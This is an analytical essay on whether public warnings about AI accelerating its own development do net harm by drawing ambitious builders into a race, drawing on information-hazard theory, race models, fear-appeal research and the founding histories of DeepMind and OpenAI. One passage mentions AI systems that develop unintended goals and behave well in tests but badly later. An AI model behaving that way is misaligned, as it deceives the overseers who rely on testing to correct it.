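# The asymmetric-audience argument about who acts on AI acceleration warnings

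## What does the argument claim, and who has made it?

Some researchers and writers warn that artificial intelligence may soon speed up its own development, with dangerous results. The asymmetric-audience argument is that these public warnings add to the danger, because they mostly move ambitious people to build the technology or seize control of it, while cautious readers worry and do nothing. "Asymmetric-audience" is a descriptive label that the writers who have made versions of the argument do not use.

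The warnings describe recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. An intelligence explosion is a very rapid rise in AI capability that recursive self-improvement might cause. If one generation of AI systems needs two years to produce its successor, the next needs one year, and the time keeps halving, the steps add up to less than four years, however many generations there are. But if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if the work has to wait for chips and slow experiments, the same loop could run for decades without an explosion. A person can therefore expect recursive self-improvement and still doubt that it will cause an intelligence explosion.

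An acceleration warning is a public statement that AI may soon speed up its own development and that this is dangerous. The forum essay *So where's this AI thing going* is a fairly typical example. Its author writes that AI is "rapidly becoming better at helping to create new, smarter and more competent AI" and expects progress to quicken. The author calls the situation scary and exciting in the same sentence, and hopes for benefits such as cures for cancer and wealth without grinding labour. The essay could frighten some readers and make others want to join in.

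### How a true statement can do harm

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced terms for this sort of harm in *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The paper sorts these hazards by what the information consists of. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. For example, a capable team that learns that a fission reaction could power a bomb may be able to work out the rest. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to a potent idea, even one that is already publicly known.

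Bostrom's explanation is that an adversary who wants the most effective way to do harm has to search through countless options. A public discussion of the worst vulnerabilities spares the adversary much of that search, and the better the defenders are at identifying what they should fear, the more useful their discussion is to the adversary. Acceleration warnings fit this description better than they fit the other two. They seldom include instructions for building an AI system, and the idea of a machine that improves itself is decades old. But a warning can persuade a capable person that this idea matters more than anything else they might work on.

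Al-Qaeda's biological weapons programme is a documented case. In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, one of the group's leaders, wrote to Muhammad Atif, the head of its Military Committee, about a book he was reading on such weapons. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quote the message in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* (2009). Al-Zawahiri wrote that, despite the weapons' extreme danger, "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention ..." by repeatedly expressing concern that anyone could make them simply from easily available materials. He and Atif started a programme the following month. Pita and Gunaratna suggest that he may have been referring to William Cohen, the US defence secretary, who held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television in November 1997 and said that the same quantity of anthrax spores, spread over Washington, would kill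 half the city's population.

The memo is good evidence that the mechanism exists. It is a private message between colleagues, not written to impress the public, and a journalist found it on a computer whose seller said that it came from Atif's office. It is weaker evidence about consequences. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, instead traced al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction to the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. The programme also failed; repeated American concern drew al-Qaeda's attention to these weapons but did not give it the means to make them. The programme started with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, its first scientist could obtain neither a disease-causing strain of anthrax nor the vaccines, and al-Qaeda abandoned its Kandahar laboratory when the US-led intervention began in October 2001.

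The AI argument is about people who do have the means. An ambitious actor is someone able to build, fund or command advanced AI who treats its power as a reason to get it first, whether for profit, status, power or fear of a rival. The motive also differs from the anthrax case. Al-Zawahiri wanted the weapons because they were dangerous, while an AI developer typically wants the power and would prefer to avoid the danger, which could fall on the developer too. So the comparison supports the claim that a warning can attract the wrong attention, but it doesn't show how often people who hear an AI warning will respond to the part about its power.

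It also does not show that silence would be better. Bostrom notes that clumsy attempts at suppression tend to backfire, because people infer that a secret is worth having. He allows that studying a risk such as human extinction could do more harm than good, though he says that one likes to believe the opposite, and he does not estimate how common such harms are. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) cite the al-Qaeda case and an older one, in which Japan concluded that biological weapons must be useful, and developed its own, after Western powers publicly renounced them in the Geneva protocols. Yet they also describe how secrecy withholds information from people who could prepare a defence. They compare how much a piece of information helps good actors with how much it helps bad ones, which depends on the audience. Openness does little harm if the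 adversaries are few and sophisticated, because they probably know the idea already or soon will, but a large number of unsophisticated adversaries might never have thought of it themselves. AI has both kinds of audience, the few expert leading developers and the many investors, engineers and officials who might yet join them.

### The premises

Put in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. An acceleration warning conveys both that advanced AI would be powerful and that it would be dangerous.
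2. Ambitious actors respond to the power: they build the technology, fund it or try to command it.
3. Cautious readers seldom act on the danger.
4. The first response outweighs the second.
5. Therefore acceleration warnings do net harm.

The first premise is hard to dispute, because a warning about a weak technology would alarm nobody. In the third premise, a cautious reader is anyone who takes the warning as a reason for restraint or protection. This definition leaves open how many cautious readers act on the warning.

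Most of the difficulty is in premise 4. Each response counts only for its counterfactual effect, which is the difference from what would have happened without the warning. An entrepreneur who would have founded an AI company anyway adds nothing to the harm, and a researcher who would have gone into safety work anyway adds nothing to the benefit. If A is the extra danger from ambitious actors who responded to the warning, and C is the danger that cautious readers removed because of it, the conclusion holds if and only if A is greater than C. Counting the people on each side does not settle this, because one founder with a billion dollars might outweigh a million worried readers, and one competent regulator might outweigh several founders.

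Premise 3 is therefore not strictly necessary. A could exceed C even if cautious readers were extremely active, provided that their efforts were ineffective or the builders' efforts were very large. It also follows that the relevant comparison is with a world in which the people who warn had kept quiet. People in that world would still have talked about AI, since companies would still have had good reason to advertise what their products could do.

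### Missing the danger, or building anyway

People who make the argument agree that warnings can lead ambitious people to work on building powerful AI, but they differ on why. Holden Karnofsky, long a leader of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, offered one explanation in *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, a 2023 post on his blog, Cold Takes. He asks the reader to imagine trying to make a friend care about AI risk. The friend needs to understand that AI could be enormously powerful within our lifetimes, and that building it too fast or too carelessly could be dangerous. The friend will not care about the danger without first believing that AI could be so powerful, which is also the easier point to understand. In Karnofsky's scenario, the friend grasps only that point, declares that the right people or countries must get there before anyone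 else, and goes to help build powerful AI as fast as possible.

In Karnofsky's terms, the friend has adopted the competition frame, which treats advanced AI mainly as a question of who builds it first, rather than the caution frame, which treats it mainly as a danger to everyone, including its builders. Karnofsky says he feels the pull of both, but he fears that people will overrate competition by default, especially people in and around governments. He also believes that something like the story has happened "in multiple significant instances", but says he should not give specific examples. He had sat on the board of OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, so he was well placed to see such cases. However, readers cannot check them or judge whether the people involved would have built AI anyway.

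*The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities?*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, describes people who, unlike the friend in this story, may have understood the warning perfectly well. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can do any intellectual task that humans can.) Engineers who hear that AI may doom humanity might go to work on it because they find the problem technically attractive, think a race is on, or expect somebody to build it anyway. Funders and executives might hear the same message and see a huge opportunity. One commenter wrote a joke dialogue in which a listener, told that a machine smarter than humans could kill everyone, replies that this "sounds like a business plan". When reminded of the danger, the listener says that if they do not build it, someone else will.

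The two accounts have different implications for how to warn people. If the problem is misunderstanding, a warning that explained the danger better would lead fewer people to build the technology, and Karnofsky accordingly goes on to advise which messages to spread. But if someone accepts the danger and expects a rival to build the technology anyway, more detail about the danger would not change that expectation, and might strengthen the wish to be first.

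The LessWrong post also claims that the influence runs both ways, so that talk of doom speeds up AI and progress in AI then spreads the talk of doom. Eliezer Yudkowsky had been writing about doom for many years, longer than almost anyone, but got an article in *Time* and a TED talk only after major advances in AI. If the claim is right, a period in which warnings and investment rise together is weak evidence for the argument, because the investment may have produced the warnings. The author expresses confidence in the individual facts but less in the framework built on them.

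Ben Landau-Taylor, who studies industrial economics, makes the harshest version of the accusation. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025), he argues that the campaigners against dangerous AI inspired the laboratories they fear. In his account, their claims that superintelligent AI is achievable and supremely powerful convinced software entrepreneurs that AI was the key to the future, and the entrepreneurs acted on that belief. As support, he cites the personal and financial ties between the movement and the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI. He expects the same thing to happen again now that the campaigners are addressing governments.

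Landau-Taylor does not himself believe that superintelligence is close. He sees no good argument for any particular date, and he rates the various premises of the case for doom between "pretty likely but not proven" and "very unlikely but not disproven". His complaint is that the campaign has failed by its own standard. This brings out something that is easy to overlook in the numbered premises: none of them requires the warning to be true. An investor needs only to believe it. (Bostrom's definitions cover true information only, so a false warning that started a race would not strictly be an attention hazard, although the harm would come about in the same way.)

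Landau-Taylor also reports raising the objection as early as 2013. He asked a couple of leading Rationalists, members of the intellectual community that formed around Yudkowsky's essays, why they thought an awareness campaign would help when it could well inspire people to speed up the research. One of them then headed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which grew out of Yudkowsky's early work. Landau-Taylor says both already knew the objection and agreed it was entirely plausible that the campaign would make things worse, but neither argued that the benefits would be greater or seemed very interested in the question.

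This is one man's recollection of private conversations, published twelve years later by someone with a case to make. It suggests that the objection was familiar before most of today's AI companies existed, and so was not invented afterwards to explain them, but it cannot show that the campaign caused anything. Landau-Taylor concedes that the 2013 version of the objection was wrong in one respect. People imagined safety researchers racing to beat a foreign project, as in the Space Race, but instead American companies competed with each other for profit.

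### Busy people with the wrong results

Landau-Taylor says nearly the opposite of premise 3, the claim that cautious readers do little. The cautious people in his essay are organised and well funded, lobby for regulation, and hold key posts in the American and British governments. He argues that their activity helps the other side. Their donors invested in AI companies, and he writes that from 2015 until 2022 leaders of the Effective Altruism movement (which tries to direct money and careers to where they do most good) openly backed a recruiting pipeline that brought talented researchers into the laboratories. If he is right, some of the danger on the ambitious side of the comparison comes from people who began as cautious readers.

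That claim is more damaging than a claim of passivity would be, and harder to establish. Idle readers contribute nothing to C, while readers who become alarmed, join a laboratory to make it safer and end up making it faster contribute to A. But the same person may make a laboratory both safer and faster, and Landau-Taylor counts the acceleration without a comparable attempt to count the safety work.

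MIRI had a reason to expect warnings to help, whatever its head said in conversation. *Raising safety-consciousness among AGI researchers*, written when MIRI was called the Singularity Institute, presents funding efforts to raise researchers' awareness as a way to reduce the risk. The institute was studying scientists who had stopped working on a topic after realising that it might be dangerous, or who had moved into advocacy or ethics out of concern about the consequences of their work. One example was Michael Michaud, who resigned from the search for extraterrestrial intelligence partly because of such worries. These people are counterexamples to premise 3 if it is read as "never". They don't show how many scientists had the same worries and carried on, because the study selected people who changed course.

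### Net harm, or a cost to manage

The strong version holds that warnings do net harm. It depends on premise 4 but not premise 3, since cautious readers may do nothing or may act without doing any good. The weak version depends only on the first two premises. It holds that warnings attract some builders, that this does real harm, and that anyone who issues a warning should try to limit it. Landau-Taylor defends the strong version. Karnofsky defends the weak version and rejects the strong one. He notes that one could argue that efforts to raise awareness have so far done more harm than good by increasing investment in AI, but says he would not agree.

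He explains in a footnote that without any of those efforts, he imagines a world with close to zero awareness of the major risks from advanced AI and hardly any community of people working on them. That world might have more time before dangerous AI arrives, but on balance it still seems worse to him. This is a strong point, because extra time is worth little if nobody uses it to prepare. However, it is a judgement about an imagined history, and it depends heavily on awareness being "close to zero". Increasingly capable systems might have alarmed people without a campaign, only later, in which case the choice is between a community that forms early but has less time and one that forms late but has more.

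Several commenters on *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities?* asked what would have happened without the warnings or the events they are blamed for. One doubted that OpenAI had been pivotal, compared with what would have happened had nobody founded it, even if warnings did help bring it about. Another argued by analogy that nobody should blame Einstein's 1905 paper on relativity for Hiroshima, or even the later letter urging President Roosevelt to pay attention to atomic bombs, without thinking hard about the alternatives. Without that letter and the military secrecy that followed, the commenter suggested, Enrico Fermi might have published his findings on graphite reactors openly. A third asked what the people who warn should have done instead. This commenter argued that silence might have slowed AI development slightly but would not have stopped it, and nobody would have heard about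 the danger. The only other option was to pretend that AI was empty hype, which the commenter thought was too obvious a lie to work.

These replies do not show that the warnings were blameless. A participant in the same thread who was sceptical of the general thesis accepted roughly the weak version, granting that OpenAI's actions had probably sped up progress and that the existence of several rival laboratories had made coordination harder. The participant then asked whether there was anything else on that scale.

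Landau-Taylor answers the appeal to preparation by denying that more time would be well spent. He thinks American institutions are getting less competent, and he would put the effort into repairing them. So he discounts C even where cautious people succeed in slowing AI down. In the LessWrong discussion of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, a commenter objected that most people who speak of buying time want it for technical research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Such research accumulates even if the government works badly. The objection seems fair, but buying time for research helps only if the research can succeed, and the same discussion includes the view that a hundred years of it might not be enough.

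In the strong version, Landau-Taylor claims both that warnings have done net harm and that they will continue to do so, but evidence for one claim is not necessarily evidence for the other. In 2013 few investors had thought about superhuman AI, and a warning could introduce them to the idea. Several of the LessWrong commenters believed that by 2023 the prospect of profit was enough to draw investors' attention without any warnings. An audience is saturated when it already knows the message, so that repeating it changes little. If ambitious actors are saturated and cautious readers are not, a campaign that did net harm in its first decade could do net good in its second.

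## Why would ambitious and cautious readers respond differently?

The asymmetric-audience argument depends on ambitious readers doing more in response to a warning than cautious readers do. The better explanations for this difference concern the readers' situations, starting with who profits from acting. Temperament alone would not explain it, since a frightened person can have as much energy as a greedy one.

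### Private gains and shared losses

A company that builds a powerful AI system keeps much of the profit, while an accident could hurt everybody. In a hypothetical case, a system would earn its developer $10 billion and impose an expected loss of $100 billion on the world, $1 billion of which would fall on the developer. The developer would gain $9 billion on balance by building it, and everyone else would bear an expected loss of $99 billion. A developer that holds back gives up the whole $10 billion and shares the added safety with people who gave up nothing.

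When a benefit reaches everyone whether or not they contributed, each person is tempted to leave the work to others, which economists call free riding. Cautious readers face this temptation too. Someone who gives up a salary to campaign for AI regulation loses all of that income but receives perhaps one eight-billionth of the benefit. Such a reader may fully believe the warning and want others to act on it, but still not act.

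*The IAEA Solution* models competition over risky technologies, where the benefits are likewise private and the risks widely spread. It finds that rivals can sometimes escape the race through a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

Rivalry increases the disadvantages of restraint. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Suppose two countries both have a capability of 10 and the multiple is one half, so each has a security of 5. If one pauses while the other advances to 12, the first country's security falls to 4. On these assumptions both countries race, but that result is almost inevitable because the formula has no term for a disaster that ruins them both. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) includes the risk of losing control of the technology,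 and concludes that racing is then no longer the best response to everything the rival might do.

Governments may race anyway. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the example of the Cold War, when neither superpower wanted the danger of nuclear war but both kept building weapons for fear of falling behind. Still, free riding better explains why ordinary readers fail to act than why builders build, since a builder who took an extinction warning literally would expect to be among the victims.

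### One defector is enough

A single developer can start a race, so avoiding one requires nearly all of them to hold back. Suppose ten developers could each build a dangerous system, and each has a one in ten chance of going ahead. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The chance that at least one goes ahead and starts a race is therefore about 65%, even though each developer has a 90% chance of holding back.

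Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, model the general problem with N agents, any one of whom could carry out an initiative. Each agent estimates the initiative's value to the world, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If p is the chance that a given agent mistakes a harmful initiative for a good one, the chance that at least one agent does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, each agent acts by mistake about 16% of the time, and with four agents the chance that at least one acts is about half.

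All of these agents want what is best for the world, but whoever goes ahead will tend to be the one who most underestimates the harm. The curse therefore doesn't depend on greed. One of the paper's possible examples is the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction and at first resolved to tell no one. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat.

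The same arithmetic makes any initiative that needs everybody harder to carry out, because a single agent can block it, as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can with a veto. A pause in AI development needs almost everybody. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for slowing AI development so that safety work could catch up, and the heads of several rival companies voiced support. But as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each firm may reason that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead.

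None of this settles whether warnings help. Suppose ten developers each have a 10% chance of going ahead, so the chance that at least one does is 65%. If a warning brings in two more developers, that figure rises to 72%. But if the warning also makes every developer a little more careful, so that each has an 8% chance of going ahead, the figure falls to 63%, slightly lower than before the warning.

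The 65% also depends on the developers deciding independently. If all ten obeyed the same law or relied on the same evidence, they might hold back together or go ahead together, and the chance of a race would be closer to 10%. Scientists have coordinated in this way before. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to a moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different sources. It held until the Asilomar conference the following February, which produced guidelines for resuming the work.

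Bostrom and colleagues also show that agents who know about the curse can allow for it by acting only on unusually favourable estimates, a point that *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* develops. They add that the contested initiative can be the disclosure of information. Applied to acceleration warnings, this means that the person most likely to issue one is the one who most overestimates the good it will do. However, their proposed remedy, deferring to the group, would have silenced some useful people. They concede that dissidents and whistleblowers have often been right to act alone, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* bases its reply on that concession.

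### Does more information make a race more dangerous?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found in a formal model that the risk of an AI disaster can rise when competing teams know more. At first, this seems to be an argument against any warning.

In their model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

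Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Each of the n teams then has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also makes disaster more likely if the team wins, which is an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en), so teams settle on that safety level, or on total safety if µ/(en) exceeds 1. If there are two teams and µ and e are both 1, each team settles on a safety level of one half, and the risk of disaster is 50%.

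The table gives the risk at full enmity for several cases, calculated from the paper's formulas. A higher µ means capability matters more and cutting corners matters less.

| Teams | µ | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More information raises risk because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, gains a reason to cut corners.

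But this information is about capabilities. Every team in the model already knows that the race to powerful AI is worth winning and that carelessness could cause a disaster, which are the two things they would learn from an acceleration warning. The result therefore doesn't carry over directly to warnings, which would affect other parts of the model, such as the number of teams. A warning might bring in more teams, and going from two to five raises the risk from 50% to 80% in the case without information, which supports the asymmetric-audience argument.

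A warning might also change e, and here the model supports the other side. Because the scale runs from disaster at 0 to success at 1, e measures how much a team minds losing compared with how much it minds a disaster. A warning that made disaster look twice as bad would halve e. For two uninformed teams with µ = 1, halving e would remove the risk.

Even the result about capabilities depends on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck. They found that public knowledge of capabilities is usually less dangerous than private knowledge, because rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less. The exception is races where a small lead is nearly decisive. Fudenberg and Koh likewise found that hidden capabilities make mutual restraint harder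 to sustain, since a firm can build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to modelling an actual warning. Two states choose whether to pause or race towards superintelligence, and a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. The key quantity is C, the harm from losing control of the AI, measured in multiples of the benefit of winning safely. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, the paper's formulas imply that a mutual pause becomes stable once C exceeds about 1.6, but that a state would pause while the other raced only once C reached about 8.9. If technological uncertainty doubles, these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

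The paper concludes that certainty about the possibility of superintelligence encourages racing, while believing that losing control would do more harm encourages a pause. An acceleration warning affects both beliefs, so its net effect on a government would depend on which one it changed more. The conclusion about certainty is the weaker of the two, because the uncertainty term in the equations determines how reliably extra speed leads to victory, which is not quite the same as whether superintelligence is possible.

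### Having something to do next

These models assume that everyone can act on what they read. An entrepreneur with capital who reads that AI will be immensely powerful can hire researchers and buy chips, but a nurse or teacher frightened by the same warning has no such obvious next step.

The communication researcher Kim Witte developed the extended parallel process model, first proposed in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals*, partly to explain why frightening messages sometimes fail. *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) says that people first judge the threat, meaning how severe it is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, they do nothing. If it seems serious, they then judge efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out.

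In this model, perceived threat determines how strongly people respond, and perceived efficacy determines the kind of response. People who believe they can avert the danger try to control it, for example by wearing sunscreen to prevent skin cancer. People who believe they can't will control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or reacting against the message. Witte calls the point where threat begins to outweigh efficacy the critical point. For people who feel moderately capable, a more frightening message works better up to that point and worse beyond it.

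Many acceleration warnings seem to fall well past the critical point for ordinary readers, since the threat may be human extinction and companies and governments control most of the remedies. Witte observes that risk messages often leave out what people can do. After Chernobyl, European authorities tried to reassure the public that their reactors were safe. But in a poll near two French nuclear power stations, only 11% of people wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know about measures to protect the public if one happened.

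Experiments support only part of the theory. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples with more than 27,000 participants. On average, frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, a modest effect. Messages that included a statement about efficacy worked better. But the analysis did not support the stronger prediction that messages without one backfire, and it found no circumstances in which fear appeals did. These results count against the claim that frightening people about AI makes them less likely to act, but they are compatible with the milder claim that most of them will do little.

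Most of this evidence also concerns threats that people can reduce for themselves. Someone who wears sunscreen is protected whatever the neighbours do, but a letter to a legislator about AI achieves little unless many other people write too. Low efficacy and free riding therefore reinforce each other, because the action seems unlikely to work and the person who takes it gets almost none of the benefit.

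Witte's categories are also hard to apply to politics. Witte counts angry protests by people living near a nuclear reactor, like denial, as a way of controlling fear. With AI, protest may be one of the few ways ordinary readers can control the danger itself. Researchers who classed protest as a defensive reaction could count a warning as a failure even when the protest put real pressure on a politician to regulate.

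### The easier half of the message

Ambitious and cautious readers may also draw different conclusions from the same warning. In Karnofsky's story, the friend understood that AI could be powerful but missed why building it could be dangerous. Karnofsky adds on Cold Takes that a message about danger can have this effect by itself, because "dangerous" tends to imply "powerful and important".

Power is a familiar idea, so an investor can easily see the appeal of a machine that can do most people's jobs. The problem of control takes more explaining, because a reader has to understand why an AI system might develop goals its makers did not intend, and why it might behave well in tests and badly later. Karnofsky worries that such claims sound like lazy anthropomorphism, as if the speaker had assumed that machines think like people.

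Even experts often don't know the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that only 21% of 111 surveyed AI experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with ideas like this. The experts broadly saw AI as either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent. For someone who sees AI as a tool, a warning about its power is mostly a reason to care who controls it, which is the competition frame.

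The survey does not show that ignorance causes the lack of concern. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and an expert can understand an idea without knowing its name. 78% of respondents also agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so most accepted the conclusion even if they had not encountered the arguments.

Listeners can also come to believe in the danger, which is the harder half of the message. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard. The median estimate of the probability of existential risk from advanced AI, if its development went unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%, and the people who had known least about the subject tended to change their estimates most. But an audience that starts at 50% is hardly typical of the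 public, and an event like this allows far more explanation than a headline. Believing in the danger also does not, by itself, give listeners anything to do about it.

### Putting numbers on the two audiences

A simple model combines these differences. The effect of a warning on each audience is the number of readers, times the share who act, times the effect of each person who acts. The figures that follow are invented.

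Suppose a warning reaches a million people, of whom 100 are ambitious actors and 999,900 are cautious readers. Two per cent of the ambitious actors respond by building, and each speeds up the arrival of dangerous AI by 3 months, for a total of 100 × 0.02 × 3 = 6 months of acceleration. Only 0.05% of the cautious readers act, or about 500 people, and each adds the equivalent of 0.01 month of preparation, for a total of 999,900 × 0.0005 × 0.01, or about 5 months. If a month of acceleration does as much harm as a month of preparation does good, the warning does slightly more harm than good.

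If the share of cautious readers who act doubles from 0.05% to 0.1%, they add about 10 months of preparation and the result reverses. Almost all cautious readers do nothing in either case, and no opinion poll could detect the difference. Even if surveys confirm that cautious readers are generally passive, that is not enough to establish the asymmetric-audience argument, because a very large audience can make up for a very small share who act.

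The answer is just as sensitive to how much would have happened without the warning. If nine in ten of the effects on ambitious readers would have happened anyway, the harm falls from 6 months to 0.6, far below the 5 months of preparation. But the same could be true of the effects on cautious readers, in which case the benefit falls to 0.5 months and the warning is again slightly harmful.

The outcome also depends on a few people, so it can differ considerably from the average. If 100 ambitious readers each have a 2% chance of acting, the expected number of new builders is two, but there is about a 13% chance of none. The results of one campaign are therefore a poor guide to the results of the next.

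The hardest assumption to defend is that months of acceleration and months of preparation can be measured on the same scale. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests why. The risk of disaster in the model depends on how far AI capability has moved ahead of a safety threshold, which represents the progress of safety research and institutions. There is no risk while capability is below the threshold, so a month of acceleration may add no risk at first. Once capability is above it, the same month increases the danger, which continues even during a pause until safety catches up.

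A month of preparation also need not offset exactly one month of acceleration. Suppose that safety advances at half the speed of capability when developers race. The cautious readers' 5 months of preparation would then offset only 2.5 months of acceleration. Someone who thought that safety research was moving in the wrong direction would give those 5 months even less weight, while someone who expected them to produce an effective treaty might give them far more.

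The two effects also cannot simply be subtracted from each other, because preparation can change how developers behave. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster progress on safety widens the range of conditions in which profit-seeking firms will choose to pace themselves, but does not guarantee it. Safety researchers recruited by a warning could therefore reduce the acceleration itself, as well as prepare for its consequences.

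## Did early warnings lead people to found AI companies?

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the leading AI developers, all had founders who said that AI might destroy humanity. Critics of the warnings regard this as their best evidence. The philosopher and historian Émile P. Torres goes furthest, arguing in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) that without people warning of doom there would probably be no race to build AGI. That is true only if the warnings changed what the founders or their funders did, and if nobody else would soon have done much the same thing. The three companies' histories differ a good deal on both points.

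### DeepMind

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, told TIME in 2023 that he had forecast a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028 more than twenty years earlier, when he was a software engineer. He made the forecast after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for optimistic predictions about technology. Legg took the forecast seriously enough to start a doctorate in AI in 2003. In 2009 he met Demis Hassabis at University College London, and the next year they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman.

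Legg also knew the warnings. Torres notes that he contributed to a mailing list Yudkowsky started in 2001, and that in 2011 he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book about Hassabis, told Yascha Mounk in *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence* (2026) that Legg and Hassabis met at a lecture on safety. But Legg says he returned to university because of an optimist's book. The mailing list's stated topics also included "strategies to accelerate the Singularity", a hypothetical event in which AI begins to redesign itself. Yudkowsky's early readers got advocacy and warnings in the same place, which makes it very hard to say how much the warnings influenced them.

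Hassabis seems to have needed no prompting. Mallaby says Hassabis was obsessed with AI in his teens, when no AI system could recognise a picture of a cat.

The people who warned about AI did help DeepMind raise money. Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel started the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on advanced AI, in 2006, and Legg and Hassabis both spoke there in 2010. According to *Book Review*, a 2026 essay on Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. At an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*, Mallaby said that Hassabis opened with a remark about the balance between the bishop and the knight because Thiel was a strong chess player, and that Thiel invited him to his house the next day. Hassabis secured about $2 million (Torres puts it at $1.85 million).

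Mallaby says there was "no plan B", because nobody but Thiel was crazy enough to back an AI company whose first product was clearly more than a decade away. If so, Torres has good grounds for the narrower claim that without the summit, DeepMind might have started later or not at all. However, Thiel had co-founded the summit and given money to Yudkowsky's institute, so he had heard about advanced AI long before he met Hassabis. The summit also covered both the promise and the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky introduced the two men in 2010, but they might also have met through a purely enthusiastic conference.

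Thiel did not end up as a cautious reader. In a lecture reported in Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer*, he described the modern Antichrist as a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer". That would fit an investor who always cared more about AI's power than its danger, but it is poor evidence of what he thought in 2010.

A conversation between Hassabis and Elon Musk, who met in 2012, is a purer example of a warning drawing its listener into AI. In Mallaby's telling, Musk said that his Mars project was the most important in science, because people could go there if anything went wrong on Earth. Hassabis replied that an AI could build its own rocket and follow them. After a long silence, Musk said that he wanted to do AI too. Musk later tried to buy DeepMind, but Hassabis objected that Musk had no serious computing power,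 and sold the company to Google in 2014 for $658 million. The story is almost too neat, and Mallaby also says that Musk wanted to be the dominant industrialist of the century, which might have led him to AI anyway.

### OpenAI

In early 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, published two blog posts that together warned of AI acceleration. The LessWrong post *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence* reproduces both. Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He wrote that with self-improving software, progress might look slow and then suddenly "go vertical", and he recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) as the best thing he had seen on the topic. He wanted governments to monitor companies working on such systems, to consider requiring human intervention at each round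 of self-improvement, and to fund safety research. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Karnofsky were among those who read drafts.

Altman's second post already contained part of a case for building AI. He wrote that ideal regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", because what happened with the first superhuman system seemed likely to be very important.

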